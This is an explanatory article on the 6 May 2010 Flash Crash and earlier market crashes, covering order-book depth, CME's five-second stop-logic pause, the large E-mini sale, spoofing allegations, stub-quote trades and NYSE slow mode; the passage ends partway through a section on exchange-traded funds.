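# What limited the damage in the 2010 Flash Crash and later market flash events

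## How electronic markets match trades, and what a flash event is

A flash event is a very large price move, up or down, that no news justifies and that mostly reverses within minutes. The best-known case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices, already lower on bad news from Europe, fell more than 5% further in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. Government bonds, currencies and crypto-assets have had flash events since. The direct harm comes from trades at the bad prices. Someone who sells at the bottom loses money even if the price recovers 15 minutes later. How many such trades happen, and whether they are later cancelled, depends largely on how trading venues match orders and on who is trading at the time.

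### The order book

On an electronic venue, such as a stock or futures exchange, a computer keeps a list of waiting offers to buy and sell, called the order book. Each offer has a price and a quantity. The waiting offers are limit orders, meaning that a buyer might offer to pay at most $99.90, for example. A market order specifies a quantity but no price. The computer matches it against the best waiting offer, then the next best, until the whole quantity has traded.

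Suppose the order book for a stock has buy orders for 2,000 shares across five price levels, and someone sends a market order to sell 800. The table shows the price levels at which those 800 shares sell, first in the full book and then in a book with half as many shares at every level.

| Buyers' price | Full book: shares wanted | Full book: shares sold | Half depth: shares wanted | Half depth: shares sold |
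|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| $99.90 | 300 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| $99.80 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| $99.70 | 500 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| $99.60 | 600 | 0 | 300 | 100 |

In the full book the last share sells for $99.80, so the order pushes the price down 20 cents. In the half-empty book the same order reaches the bottom level and the price falls 40 cents, though nothing about the company has changed. If the quantities are halved again, the five levels hold only 500 shares, and the other 300 sell at whatever price is bid below them. That may be a stub quote, a placeholder of perhaps one cent that its owner never expected to trade at. Some shares traded at a penny on 6 May 2010, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, the US regulators for futures and for shares.

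Depth, or liquidity, is the quantity that traders can buy or sell near the current price. SIFMA's *Market Structure Matters* (2021), a primer from the US securities industry's trade association, defines liquidity as the ability to trade without moving the price much.

### Who supplies the depth

Much of the depth in an order book comes from market makers, firms that quote both a buying and a selling price and earn the difference. A market maker that buys at $100.00 and sells at $100.10 makes ten cents a share, if the price doesn't move before it has done both. In a falling market it ends up with shares it paid too much for, so it constantly revises its quotes. Citadel (2020), a trading firm with an interest in defending the practice, explains that when somebody buys from a market maker, the firm may want to raise both its quotes, which means cancelling the buy order it already had in the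 book. Some firms cancel the vast majority of the orders they enter. This is ordinary risk control, but it means that the depth shown on a screen may be gone a moment later, and a book can go from the second column of the table to the fourth without a single trade.

Rules did little to keep market makers in the market in 2010. In shares, market makers had a duty to quote on both sides, but they could technically meet it with a stub quote, priced too far from the market to be likely to trade. Futures exchanges were not required to have market makers. CME, the Chicago exchange that runs the main US share-index futures, rewarded firms for continuous quoting in some of its less active index contracts, but the CFTC and SEC do not list its largest index contract among them.

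High-frequency traders overlap with market makers. Their programs trade in fractions of a second, cancel many of their orders soon after sending them, and aim to end the day holding roughly nothing. They account for much of the trading volume but can absorb very little net buying or selling. According to the regulators' final report of September 2010, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they typically keep their combined holdings in the largest index future within three or four thousand contracts in either direction. At 2010 prices that is about $165 million to $220 million, less than 0.2% of that contract's average daily volume. The same report warns that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity, especially in volatile markets. Fast firms produce a lot of volume by passing the same contracts back and forth.

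Slow buyers are investors, such as pension funds and asset managers, who buy when the price is below their estimate of value. They can hold more than fast trading firms can, but they need minutes or longer to react, since a person may have to notice the price, check that it is not an error or a response to real news, and decide whether to buy. So in the first seconds of a fall, only the fast firms can react, and they have little room to hold what others are selling.

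### How one sale leads to others

A stop order becomes a live order to sell once the price falls to a set level, or to buy once it rises to one. Investors use stop orders to limit their losses. If the example included a stop order to sell 300 shares with a trigger at $99.70, the large sale would not trigger it in the full book, where the price falls only to $99.80. In the half-depth book, the price would pass $99.70 and trigger the order. It would sell 200 shares to the remaining buyers at $99.60, and the other 100 would push the price lower and might trigger the next stop order. The CFTC and SEC suspected a chain reaction of this kind in some shares in 2010, but had not established it by the time of their preliminary report. CME already had two precautions against such chain reactions. It limited how far below its trigger a stop order could sell, and its computer paused trading for a few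 seconds when it detected that waiting stop orders were about to set one another off.

Selling also spreads from one market to another, and two products matter most in this process. An index future is a contract whose value follows a share index and which the two sides settle in cash rather than shares. The E-mini, CME's future on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, is worth $50 times the index, or $55,000 when the index stands at 1,100. Investors who want to cut their exposure to the whole market can sell E-minis in one place instead of selling shares in 500 companies in many places. About 2.1 million E-minis traded each day in April 2010, but the contracts outstanding that May were worth about $152 billion, roughly one percent of the value of the US stock market.

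An exchange-traded fund, or ETF, is a fund whose shares trade like a stock and should track the value of its holdings. Certain large firms can swap big blocks of shares with the fund for the underlying holdings, or do the reverse, which keeps the share price in line with the value of the holdings. If a share trades at $99 while the holdings behind it are worth $100, one of these firms can buy shares, swap them for the holdings and make $1 per share. The buying pushes the share price back up.

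Arbitrage is buying an asset where it is cheap and selling an equivalent where it is expensive. If heavy selling pushes the E-mini future down to 1,095 while the shares in the index still add up to 1,100, an arbitrageur can buy the future, sell the shares and gain $250 a contract before costs. The trade adds a buyer for the future and a seller for the shares, so it passes selling pressure from one market to the other. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* that this spread the disruption within minutes on 6 May 2010. Arbitrage can spread a rebound in the same way.

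### Speed, size and reversal

A table in SEC (2010), slides for a joint meeting with the CFTC, shows how the 2010 crash compares with the definition of a flash event. The S&P 500 was 4.35% below the previous day's close at 2:40 p.m., 8.58% below at its low between 2:45 and 2:47, and 4.90% below at 3:00. The index lost a little over four percentage points in about six minutes and regained nearly nine-tenths of that within 15 minutes. The Greek debt crisis plausibly caused the fall before 2:40, which was not part of the flash event.

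No single percentage defines a flash event in every market, because a move that would be astonishing in a government bond is normal for a crypto-asset. Whether the price reverses matters more to the definition than how far it moves. A ten percent drop in a minute on news of a fraud is not a flash event if the price stays down, because the news justifies the lower price.

October 1987 shows what a crash without quick reversal looks like. On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash under the chairmanship of Nicholas Brady, traced the start of the slide to real news the week before, a bad trade deficit and a tax bill that hurt takeover stocks. The selling then fed on itself. Many large investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy in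 which a computer model tells the investor to hold less in shares as prices fall, and they carried it out mostly by selling index futures. The Task Force wrote of an "illusion of liquidity": these investors had planned on a depth that was there for any one of them and not for all of them at once. (How much of the crash to blame on them remains disputed. They made roughly 40% of the futures sales that day, leaving out market makers, but the acting head of the CFTC said that the trading records did not fit the story of a spiral between futures and shares.)

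*A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) describes the crash hour by hour. By 10:00 on Monday, 95 of the shares in the S&P 500 had still not opened, so the published index was based partly on old prices while futures were already falling. Arbitrageurs saw a gap between the index and the futures and sold shares. When the shares opened far lower, the arbitrageurs rushed to buy futures to cover themselves, and prices rose briefly before new selling pushed them down again. On Tuesday the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, promised to supply liquidity, and the market rose at the open, then sank again. It rose once more when the Chicago exchanges suspended trading in index options and futures around midday, and fell when the futures reopened just after one. A lasting rise came only later that afternoon, as companies announced they would buy back their own shares.

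Even that was a partial recovery. The Dow gained 10.15% on the Wednesday, but a month after the crash it had still won back less than a third of Monday's loss. Because the losses lasted overnight, CME's clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, had to collect cash from those who had lost money, and it demanded about ten times the usual amount. By noon on Tuesday, two of its members had not received money it owed them, and false rumours spread that it was insolvent. The Federal Reserve had to press the big banks to keep credit flowing. A clearing house mostly avoids this strain when prices fall and recover before the close.

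### The first circuit breakers

The halts of October 1987 were improvised. The Task Force wanted planned halts in place of what it called "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure", a phrase the CFTC and SEC quote. Since shares, options and futures behaved as one market, the halts had to cover all three together. In October 1988 US exchanges adopted the first market-wide circuit breakers. A fall of 250 points in the Dow, then about 12%, stopped trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points stopped it for two. Regulators wanted to give people time to find out what was going on and let buyers and sellers come back into balance, not to keep prices from reaching a new level.

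Robert Kirby, a member of Brady's panel, complained in the Los Angeles Times article *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility* that a 250-point trigger was far too late and that he would rather see a 15-minute halt after 100 points. Gould (1988), by contrast, argued in testimony that June that narrow limits and frequent shutdowns would themselves disrupt the market. There was some evidence for this worry. On the Monday of the crash, the SEC's chairman had mentioned in passing that he might discuss a brief halt, and traders who feared being stuck with their positions reportedly sold faster.

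Exchanges first used the circuit breakers on 27 October 1997, when the Dow had fallen 350 points, the trigger at the time. Trading stopped for half an hour, and within 24 minutes of its restart prices had fallen to the next trigger, which ended the session. Almost everyone agreed that the day's loss of about 7% did not justify closing the market. In 1998 regulators approved higher triggers of 10%, 20% and 30%, along with a rule that a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. would not halt trading. These rules were still in force on 6 May 2010. The Dow's low that day, at about 2:46 p.m., was 9.16% below the previous close, so the circuit breakers developed after the 1987 crash played no part in stopping the fall.

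### Three ways to limit the damage

Something else must have limited the damage in 2010. There are three candidates: participants can stop trading, a venue can stop matching orders, and a venue can cancel trades it has already executed.

In an annulment, the venue declares certain trades clearly erroneous after they have been executed and cancels them, so the seller gets the shares back and the buyer gets the money back. This is easiest before settlement, the final exchange of asset and money. The drawback is that a buyer who steps in during a crash needs to know that the purchase will stand, and each cancellation makes that a little less certain.

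When a venue stops matching orders, no new trades happen there at bad prices, and slow buyers get some of the time they need. But trading in the same asset, or a close substitute, may continue elsewhere. This was a problem in 2010 for US shares, which traded on many venues, whereas the E-mini traded on one.

A market maker that switches off its programs when prices look wrong avoids losses that could put it out of business, and a seller who does the same takes pressure off the price. But the market maker's withdrawal also removes its buy orders from the book, so anyone who still has to sell does so under the conditions in the table's half-depth column, or worse ones. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) similarly concluded that automated trading in general has improved liquidity in normal conditions, but that some kinds of it may make periods of stress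 worse.

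## 6 May 2010: the fall in index futures and the five-second pause

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. If share prices fell further, its gains on the futures would roughly offset the losses on its shares. No trader had changed its E-mini position by as much in a single day that year. The CFTC and SEC staffs put this sale at the centre of their final account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*. The staffs did not name the seller, as CNNMoney (2010) noted, but Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, identify it as Waddell & Reed.

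Investors were nervous before the sale began. At a hearing two weeks later, recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010), CFTC chairman Gary Gensler said that by the middle of the day a key measure of volatility was 61% above the previous day's level and investors were moving into Treasury bonds and gold. The E-mini fell from about 1142 at 2:00 p.m. to a low of 1056 at 2:45:28.

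### A seller that followed the volume

Waddell & Reed sold through a program that aimed to match 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale took. Such a limit is meant to keep the seller's share of trading small enough that the sale does not push the price down much.

At 9% of volume, the program could sell 75,000 contracts only after the market had traded about 833,000, some two-fifths of an average day's volume at the time. Gensler thought the sale would have taken up to several hours on other days. On 6 May, more than a million contracts traded between 2:30 and 3:00, and the program finished in about 20 minutes.

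Because the program's limit was 9% of trading volume, its selling target rose as trading increased. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) records 73,880 E-minis traded between 2:30 and 2:35, or about 14,800 a minute, and 247,653 between 2:40 and 2:45, or about 49,500 a minute. The target therefore more than tripled in ten minutes, from roughly 1,330 contracts a minute to roughly 4,460, while the price was falling.

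The extra volume would have done less harm if it had come from investors who wanted to own the contracts. High-frequency traders bought many of the fund's first contracts, alongside longer-term investors and arbitrageurs. But the high-frequency traders soon sold again, often to one another, which added to the volume without adding anyone willing to keep the contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of high-frequency traders and market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts, while the program sold about 35,000 before the pause, so others had to take the rest.

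The program sold more in response to all of this reselling. If it sold one contract and the buyers resold that contract three times within the minute, the market would record four trades. Since 9% of four is 0.36, the original sale would lead to about a third of a contract of further selling a minute later. With ten resales, it would lead to 0.99 of a contract. Below that level, the effect of any one sale dies away, so the reselling of the program's own contracts could not easily have kept it selling. But the program also responded to everyone else's trading, including trades between firms that had never dealt with the fund.

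The steepest part of the fall began at about 2:42. Aldrich and colleagues calculate that the E-mini lost nearly 5% in the three and a half minutes before the pause. According to Gensler, some large traders began to limit their involvement just before 2:45. By 2:45:28, buy orders in the order book totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. The program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, nearly forty times the total of those buy orders.

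Traders could see little sign of this in the gap between the best buying and selling prices. *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010), the testimony of CME's chief executive, put the gap at a quarter of a point, the smallest possible, for most of the hour from 2:00 to 3:00. From a narrow gap, a trader can tell what it costs to sell one contract, but not how far the price will fall if they sell 500.

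Meanwhile, the selling was reaching the stock market almost instantly. Aldrich and colleagues compared each change in the E-mini's price in Chicago with the orders traders then added to or removed from Nasdaq's book for SPY, an ETF that tracks the S&P 500. The orders began to change seven to eight milliseconds after the E-mini's price did, not much longer than a signal takes to travel between the two exchanges.

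### The last second before the pause

At 2:45:27 the E-mini was trading just under 1070. Donohue described the sequence of events that followed. The exchange reported only totals for the contracts sold, so two of the quantities below are approximate figures obtained by subtraction.

| What happened | Contracts sold | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Several traders sold | about 700 | 1062.00 |
| A stop order with a trigger at 1062 went off | 150 | 1060.25 |
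| That fall set off further stop orders | about 100 | 1059.00 |
| A stop order with a trigger at 1059 went off | 150 | 1056.00 |

The price fell 12.75 points, or 1.2%, in about half a second, on the sale of some 1,100 contracts worth about $58 million. It fell the last six points in five milliseconds, on the sale of some 400 contracts, all from stop orders. For a fraction of a millisecond, the gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer was 6.5 points, 26 times its usual size.

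CME did not let a stop order in the E-mini sell more than three points below its trigger, and any unsold part stayed in the book as an offer at that lowest price. So the order at 1062 could not sell below 1059, and the order at 1059 could not sell below 1056, where it finished. The limit restrained each stop order when the book was empty, but a chain of them could still push the price down in three-point steps, and Donohue said that the trade at 1056 would have set off more stop orders.

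CME's first account, which its executive chairman gave to a House subcommittee six weeks earlier, was slightly different. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010) says the first 150-contract order pushed the price to 1058.25, not 1060.25. It also says that renewed buying from several firms absorbed the selling at 1056. Donohue did not mention those buyers and spoke of the stop orders that were about to be triggered. Both may be true, since there can be buyers and more stop orders at 1056, but the two accounts give different impressions of how close the market was to falling further.

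### Five seconds without matching

CME had an automatic safeguard against chain reactions of stop orders, called stop logic, which checked whether the orders were about to trade too far from the price at which the chain had started. The limit for the E-mini was six points, a little over half a percent. The stop orders had taken the price from 1062 to 1056, and any further trades would have gone past the limit, so at 2:45:28 the computer stopped matching orders for five seconds.

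During those five seconds, traders could enter new limit orders and change or cancel existing orders, but the computer rejected new market orders. It then restarted trading with the same kind of auction that opens each trading day, in which the exchange calculates a single starting price from the waiting orders before it resumes matching them one by one. Pauses lasted from 5 to 20 seconds depending on the product, and the E-mini's lasted ten seconds outside regular hours.

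The six-point limit was also CME's "no-bust range", within which it would not cancel trades. CME paused trading at the edge of that range and so avoided trades it might later have had to consider cancelling. It cancelled no futures trades that day.

Stop logic was designed for a narrower problem than a large fall in price, and it interrupted this one only because the price had reached a cluster of stop orders. The E-mini had already lost almost 5% in a few minutes without triggering it, because ordinary sell orders had caused most of the decline. CME's other safeguards had not slowed the decline either. The exchange rejected single orders for more than 2,000 contracts and orders to sell at more than 12 points below the last price. These rules catch typing errors, but a program that sends many smaller orders close to the current price breaks neither of them.

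The pause worked partly because sellers had almost nowhere else to trade E-minis, so they had to wait. Eric Noll of Nasdaq told the Senate Banking Committee that the pause was in effect a market-wide halt because CME handled nearly all trading in S&P 500 futures.

Trading resumed at 2:45:33 at 1056.75, three-quarters of a point above the low. Within about three minutes the price had risen nearly 4%, to 1097. It then rose more slowly. Aldrich and colleagues report that the E-mini was back at its pre-crash level by 2:55, while the regulators' staffs report that it was nearly there by 3:08.

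Waddell & Reed's program was selling all through the first part of this rebound. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and sold the other 40,000 or so by about 2:51, which means that on average it sold at least twice as fast while the price was recovering as it had while the price was collapsing. Whatever the sale did to start the fall, then, its end did not start the recovery. Enough buyers had come back to absorb the same seller at a faster pace and at higher prices. (Whether the pause brought them back is a separate dispute.)

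The link to the stock market was slower to recover. Aldrich and colleagues found that after the pause Nasdaq's order book for SPY stopped responding to price changes in Chicago, and that the usual pattern did not return until roughly 2:55. For about three minutes from shortly after 2:46:30, traders paid more for SPY than for the future, at times by five index points or more, a gap that arbitrage would normally close. Aldrich and colleagues conjecture that arbitrageurs could not close it because they had spent the fall buying futures in Chicago and selling shares in New York, had no chance to reverse those trades in a market that moved only one way, and had reached the limits set by the firms that guaranteed their positions. Some shares kept falling during these minutes, even as the futures rose.

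### What caused the fall

According to the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the large sale came when volatility was high and market depth was already thinning, and the program executed it without accounting for either. They did not claim that one fund could crash a healthy market. Gensler had given senators an early version of this account, saying that ten accounts predominated in the E-mini that afternoon and that all but one of them both bought and sold. The remaining account only sold, and made up about 9% of the trading.

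The fund's 75,000 contracts were only 9% of the trading, but they mattered because they were all sales. Most of the other 91% came from traders who were both buying and selling, and a firm that buys 5,000 contracts and sells 5,000 puts no lasting pressure on the price.

CME Group's account differed from the staffs' and came out before theirs was finished. Four days after the crash, CME wrote that it had found no undue concentration of activity among algorithmic traders or any other type of trader. It suggested that the problem might lie in the inconsistent rules of the many venues where shares trade. Donohue added that nobody had reported an erroneous futures trade. He argued that without the futures market, the same selling would have gone somewhere less liquid and done more damage.

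The last point is plausible but impossible to test. The rest of CME's argument mostly concerns the period after 2:45. Inconsistent rules among share venues help to explain why particular shares kept falling then, but not why index futures had already lost 5%, and CME itself accepted that the E-mini had slightly led SPY on the way down. CME's evidence that futures were the calmer market is also strongest for the period after the price had turned. After adjusting for contract size, CME found that trading in the E-mini was 4.2 times that in SPY between 2:40 and 2:45, and 7.7 times between 2:50 and 2:55. CME also had an obvious interest in the answer, since the fall had begun on its exchange.

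Another dispute is over the kind of orders the fund sent. Market orders to sell push the price down directly, while limit orders can wait for a buyer. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Nanex, a firm that sells and analyses market data, argued that the fund had never sent an order that would trade at once, which would make it a much more passive seller than the staff report suggests. Menkveld and Yueshen, who obtained Waddell & Reed's trading records, found that half its sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders. This weakens Nanex's claim considerably, but it also means that much of the sale waited for buyers.

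Aldrich and colleagues re-examined the crash using the E-mini's order book, recorded to the millisecond and ten price levels deep on each side. They concluded that the data fit the staff report's explanation that unsettled conditions, together with the size of the fund's sale and the way it was carried out, were enough to account for the crash. They also found that trades in SPY started to reach the public record late as the fall began, which the regulators had not discussed. The delay grew, and when it reached 90 seconds, the late trades began to be labelled as delayed. Prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders who suspected that they were looking at old prices would have had good reason to withdraw their orders, and to return once they could tell which prices were old. But heavy trading could equally have caused the delays, and the pause in Chicago came at almost the same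 moment as the labelling. The researchers call these observations preliminary and tenuous.

In 2015 the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London, of spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel in order to give other traders a false picture of supply and demand. The authorities said that his program typically offered 2,400 E-mini contracts for sale, with 600 at each price level from the fourth-best to the seventh-best selling price. Buyers were unlikely to reach orders that far from the market, but other traders would see them and might sell too. The authorities alleged that this had materially contributed to the Flash Crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea does not establish that he caused the crash.

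The paper tested the causal claim using the ratio of contracts offered for sale to contracts bid for. In the hour before the crash, this ratio was far higher than usual. The excess sell orders were all at about the fifth price level or further from the best price, while the first four levels looked fairly balanced. Sarao's program would produce roughly this pattern. But several days in late April and early May had similar ratios and no crash.

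The paper then tested whether an imbalance in the order book predicts a falling price. Across 34 trading days between April 2010 and August 2011, it compared the imbalance in each five-second interval with the price change in the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 contracts for sale at Sarao's usual levels was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). The E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the minutes before the pause, some 37,000 times as much. A second method, which let effects build up over about two minutes, also put the fall at no more than about 0.02 basis points. The link between these orders and the price was statistically weaker when the sample left out 6 May, as one would expect if Sarao happened to be spoofing heavily on a day when something else drove prices down.

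This is strong evidence against the idea that the fake orders pushed the price down step by step, but weaker evidence against a rarer effect. An average over 34 days, most of them far calmer, is a poor guide to how traders react to a large volume of sell orders when buyers are disappearing. Aldrich and colleagues similarly concede that nobody could later rule out the possibility that some firms' programs were watching the deep levels of the book and that what they found there led slower investors to leave the market. They still think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and add that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen that his orders would have such an effect.

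## 6 May 2010: shares and funds that kept falling after the futures recovered

By 2:46 p.m. on 6 May the E-mini was rising again, but many individual shares and funds had not yet reached their lowest prices. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $41.78 at 2:00 and sold for one cent at 2:47:54. By then the Dow was already recovering. Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chairman, told the Senate Banking Committee that the Dow regained 543 points in about a minute and a half after its low, more than half of what it had lost that day.

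The table shows when the most extreme trades happened. CFTC and SEC staff compiled the figures from trades that the exchanges later cancelled, and compared each price with the same security's price at 2:40.

| Period | Trades at least 60% below the 2:40 price | Of those, at under five cents | Trades at least 60% above the 2:40 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:40 to 2:45 | 90 | 6 | 0 |
| 2:45 to 2:50 | 11,290 | 5,158 | 156 |
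| 2:50 to 2:55 | 3,572 | 1,928 | 1,130 |
| 2:55 to 3:00 | 1,914 | 175 | 93 |

Nearly all of the E-mini's fall came before 2:45:28, but hardly any of the extreme trades did. So these trades came from a shortage of buyers in particular securities that was separate from the market's fall and got worse while the market as a whole recovered. Some securities also had a shortage of sellers, which was most severe after 2:50, when buyers were rushing in as prices rebounded.

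### Why firms stopped quoting

The CFTC and SEC's final report, published in September 2010, relies largely on interviews with trading firms to explain this shortage. Many firms had set their programs to stop trading if prices moved too far too fast, or if the incoming data looked wrong. The collapse in the index set off these pauses at many firms at nearly the same time.

People then had to decide what to do. They checked whether the prices were real or a data error, a reasonable worry when some trade reports were arriving more than a minute late. They also checked how much the firm had already lost and how close it was to its position limits. They had to consider that exchanges might cancel some of the day's trades. A firm that bought a share cheaply and sold a similar one as a hedge would be left with only the hedge if an exchange cancelled the purchase. Because so many kinds of securities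 were falling together, some traders feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

Some firms resumed trading. Others widened their quotes. A firm that had been offering to buy at $39.98 and sell at $40.00, for example, might return offering to buy at $38 and sell at $42. A significant number left the market. Some traded by hand, but could keep up with only a few of their usual securities. These responses took minutes, while sell orders kept arriving every few milliseconds.

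The withdrawal also added sell orders to the exchanges. Small investors' orders often don't reach an exchange, because their brokers pass them to a firm that fills them from its own account. On 6 May many of these firms sent most of the orders to the exchanges instead, just as the order books were losing buyers.

Schapiro told the Senate Banking Committee that firms that withdrew may have acted properly under the rules, since the danger may have exceeded what their risk models allowed. Some high-frequency firms had no duty to quote. At the same hearing, Senator Jim Bunning said it troubled him that firms claiming to be market makers had contributed to the drop by pulling out.

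Trading data suggest that the retreat from the market was not general. The CFTC and SEC staffs asked every share exchange for the activity of its ten largest suppliers of liquidity between 2:00 and 3:00. Together, these firms supplied more liquidity than they used throughout the hour, and they supplied more as trading surged at about 2:40. But the totals could hide large differences between firms. They also count shares without regard to price, so a firm that bought 1,000 shares far below their value counts the same as one that bought them at a fair price. Most likely, many large firms stayed in the busiest securities while others left, and some securities lost nearly all their buyers.

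### Trades at a cent and at $100,000

The highest price offered for Accenture shares on any exchange fell from about $30 to one cent in the seven seconds before 2:47:54. Trades at one cent continued until 2:48:01. Within a single second, some shares sold for one cent and others for more than $30. A market maker would ordinarily have bought at a few dollars and sold at thirty, but nobody did so during those few seconds.

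The orders that traded at a cent were stub quotes, which became the best price available once every serious buy order had gone. A person looking at the screen would probably have refused to sell, but the exchanges' computers matched market orders with them automatically. (US regulators later banned stub quotes.)

According to the CFTC and SEC, short sales, in which the seller delivers borrowed shares, made up about 70% of the sales against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50 and about 90% in the next five minutes. Nobody would knowingly borrow a $40 share to sell it for a cent, so programs probably sent most of these orders without a price limit. Some may have come from firms handling customers' sales. If such a firm sells on an exchange before buying the shares from its customer, its sale can count as short.

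The difference between venues also suggests that stub quotes mattered. The electronic exchange BATS did not renew stub quotes after they traded. It handled 16.5% of all trades between 2:40 and 3:00 but only 5.3% of those that the exchanges later cancelled. Nasdaq handled 28.8% of the trades and 59.3% of the cancelled ones. The staffs thought BATS's practice might explain its low share of cancelled trades but had not shown that it did.

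Stub quotes to sell were set far above market prices. Shares of the auction house Sotheby's traded at about $32 at 2:00 and sold for $99,999.9999 at 2:57:08. The lowest offer on the exchanges was still at a sensible price that second, so the order must have reached offers deeper in some venue's book. A high stub quote can cause a far larger loss than a low one. Someone who sells 100 shares of a $32 stock for a cent each loses about $3,200, while someone who buys 100 shares at $100,000 each owes $10 million unless the exchange cancels the trade.

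### What the withdrawal prevented

A market maker that had kept buying would have taken losses it might not have survived. Procter & Gamble's shares fell from more than $60 to $39.37 in about three and a half minutes. A firm that bought 100,000 of them at $55 on the way down would have been losing almost $1.6 million at the low, in just one of the hundreds of stocks it might be quoting. The price was back above $60 about a minute later, so the firm would have made money by holding on, but it could not have known that. If its losses had used up its capital, it would have had to sell its shares into the falling market and could not have returned to quote afterwards. Nobody can say how many firms would have failed this way, but those that stopped in time still had the capital to resume quoting.

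Little trading took place at the worst prices. The CFTC and SEC staffs counted about two billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00, worth $56.7 billion. About 98% of those shares traded within 10% of their 2:40 prices. About 3.6 million shares, or 0.18% of the total, sold at losses of 90% or more. These sales averaged about 300 shares each, so large investors were not selling whole portfolios at a cent. Most would-be sellers either set a minimum price or stopped selling.

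The damage was also concentrated in a minority of securities. Roughly 86% of US-listed securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price throughout the decline, as did 26 of the 30 companies in the Dow. IBM fell about 5%, from $122 to $116, and was back at $120 by 2:48. But about 200 securities briefly lost almost all their value.

The withdrawal only partly explains these totals. Many securities held up because some firms kept quoting in them. If every firm had left, far more trades would have happened at a cent, so each firm could safely step aside only while enough others stayed.

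### The New York exchange's slow mode

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had its own price triggers, called liquidity replenishment points, to slow a fall. When a share's price reached one, the exchange temporarily replaced automatic matching with a manual auction, in which a market maker assigned to the share looked for more buyers or sellers. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Schapiro compared the triggers to a speed bump. In a steep fall, a share could stay in the manual auction for some time, or return to automatic trading and hit the next trigger almost immediately.

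Between 2:30 and 3:00 on 6 May, about 1,000 securities went into slow mode for more than a second, up from just over 200 in the previous half-hour. But the NYSE could slow only its own trading. Its quotes remained visible during the auction, but nobody could trade against them immediately, and the rules allowed other venues and brokers to bypass them.

For example, suppose the NYSE has buy orders for 5,000 shares at $58, while all other venues together have buy orders for 600 shares between $57 and $50. When the NYSE is trading automatically, a market order to sell 1,000 shares gets $58 for all of them. If the NYSE is in slow mode and the seller's broker does not wait, 600 shares sell on the other venues at prices between $57 and $50, and the other 400 go to whoever is bidding below $50, even though the buy orders at $58 are still on the NYSE.

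Procter & Gamble went into slow mode at 2:45:52 and reached its low 83 seconds later, at 2:47:15. Accenture went into slow mode at 2:46:10 and first traded at one cent 104 seconds later. The exchanges cancelled trades in Accenture, but the NYSE had no trades of its own to cancel that day, so the one-cent trades must have happened on other venues. This is consistent with orders bypassing the NYSE for thinner markets. It does not prove that slow mode caused the collapse, because a rapidly falling price also triggers slow mode. Procter & Gamble had been falling since 2:44, nearly two minutes before its slow mode began.

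In their preliminary report, the CFTC and SEC staffs described two opposing views of slow mode without choosing between them. One was that it made prices more volatile by driving orders to other venues and reducing the liquidity available to those orders. The other was that it gave buyers time to reach the New York Stock Exchange and absorb some of the excess selling. Both effects could have occurred in the same share. A seller who waited for the auction could benefit from the extra buyers, while one whose broker sent the order elsewhere could get a much worse price.

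The staffs' figures for listings suggest that slow mode was not the main cause of the most extreme prices. Nearly 83% of the securities with cancelled trades did not trade on the NYSE at all, so its slow mode could not have affected them directly. Exchanges cancelled trades in 56 of the 3,277 securities with their main listing on the NYSE (1.7%) and in 42 of the 2,946 with theirs on Nasdaq (1.4%). If slow mode had been very harmful or very protective, one might expect a bigger difference. The comparison is rough, because the two groups contain different kinds of companies, and it leaves out falls of less than 60%, such as Procter & Gamble's.

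### Why the market-wide circuit breaker did not halt trading

A halt across all venues would have left brokers nowhere else to send their orders. The market-wide circuit breaker was designed to impose one, but the Dow fell just over 9%, short of even the lowest trigger of 10%, which had lapsed for the day at 2:30. By then, only a 20% fall would have stopped trading, which would have required the Dow to lose roughly another 1,200 points.

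The circuit breaker was also poorly suited to this part of the crash because it tracked the Dow. The exchanges cancelled trades in none of the Dow's 30 companies and in only 12 members of the S&P 500. Hundreds of smaller companies and funds could therefore trade at a cent without moving either index much. By the time most of them did, the Dow was already rising away from the trigger. A trigger set at a smaller fall might have stopped the market before 2:45 and prevented many of these trades, but it would also have stopped the much larger volume of trading at reasonable prices.

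### Why exchange-traded funds fell furthest

ETFs made up about a tenth of the securities trading that afternoon but 70% of those in which exchanges cancelled trades. The CFTC and SEC staffs counted 227 ETFs with cancelled trades, out of 838. ETFs also accounted for more than nine in ten of the shares that sold at losses of 90% or more between 2:40 and 3:00. Schapiro told the Senate Banking Committee that over a quarter of all ETFs temporarily fell to less than half their 2:00 price.

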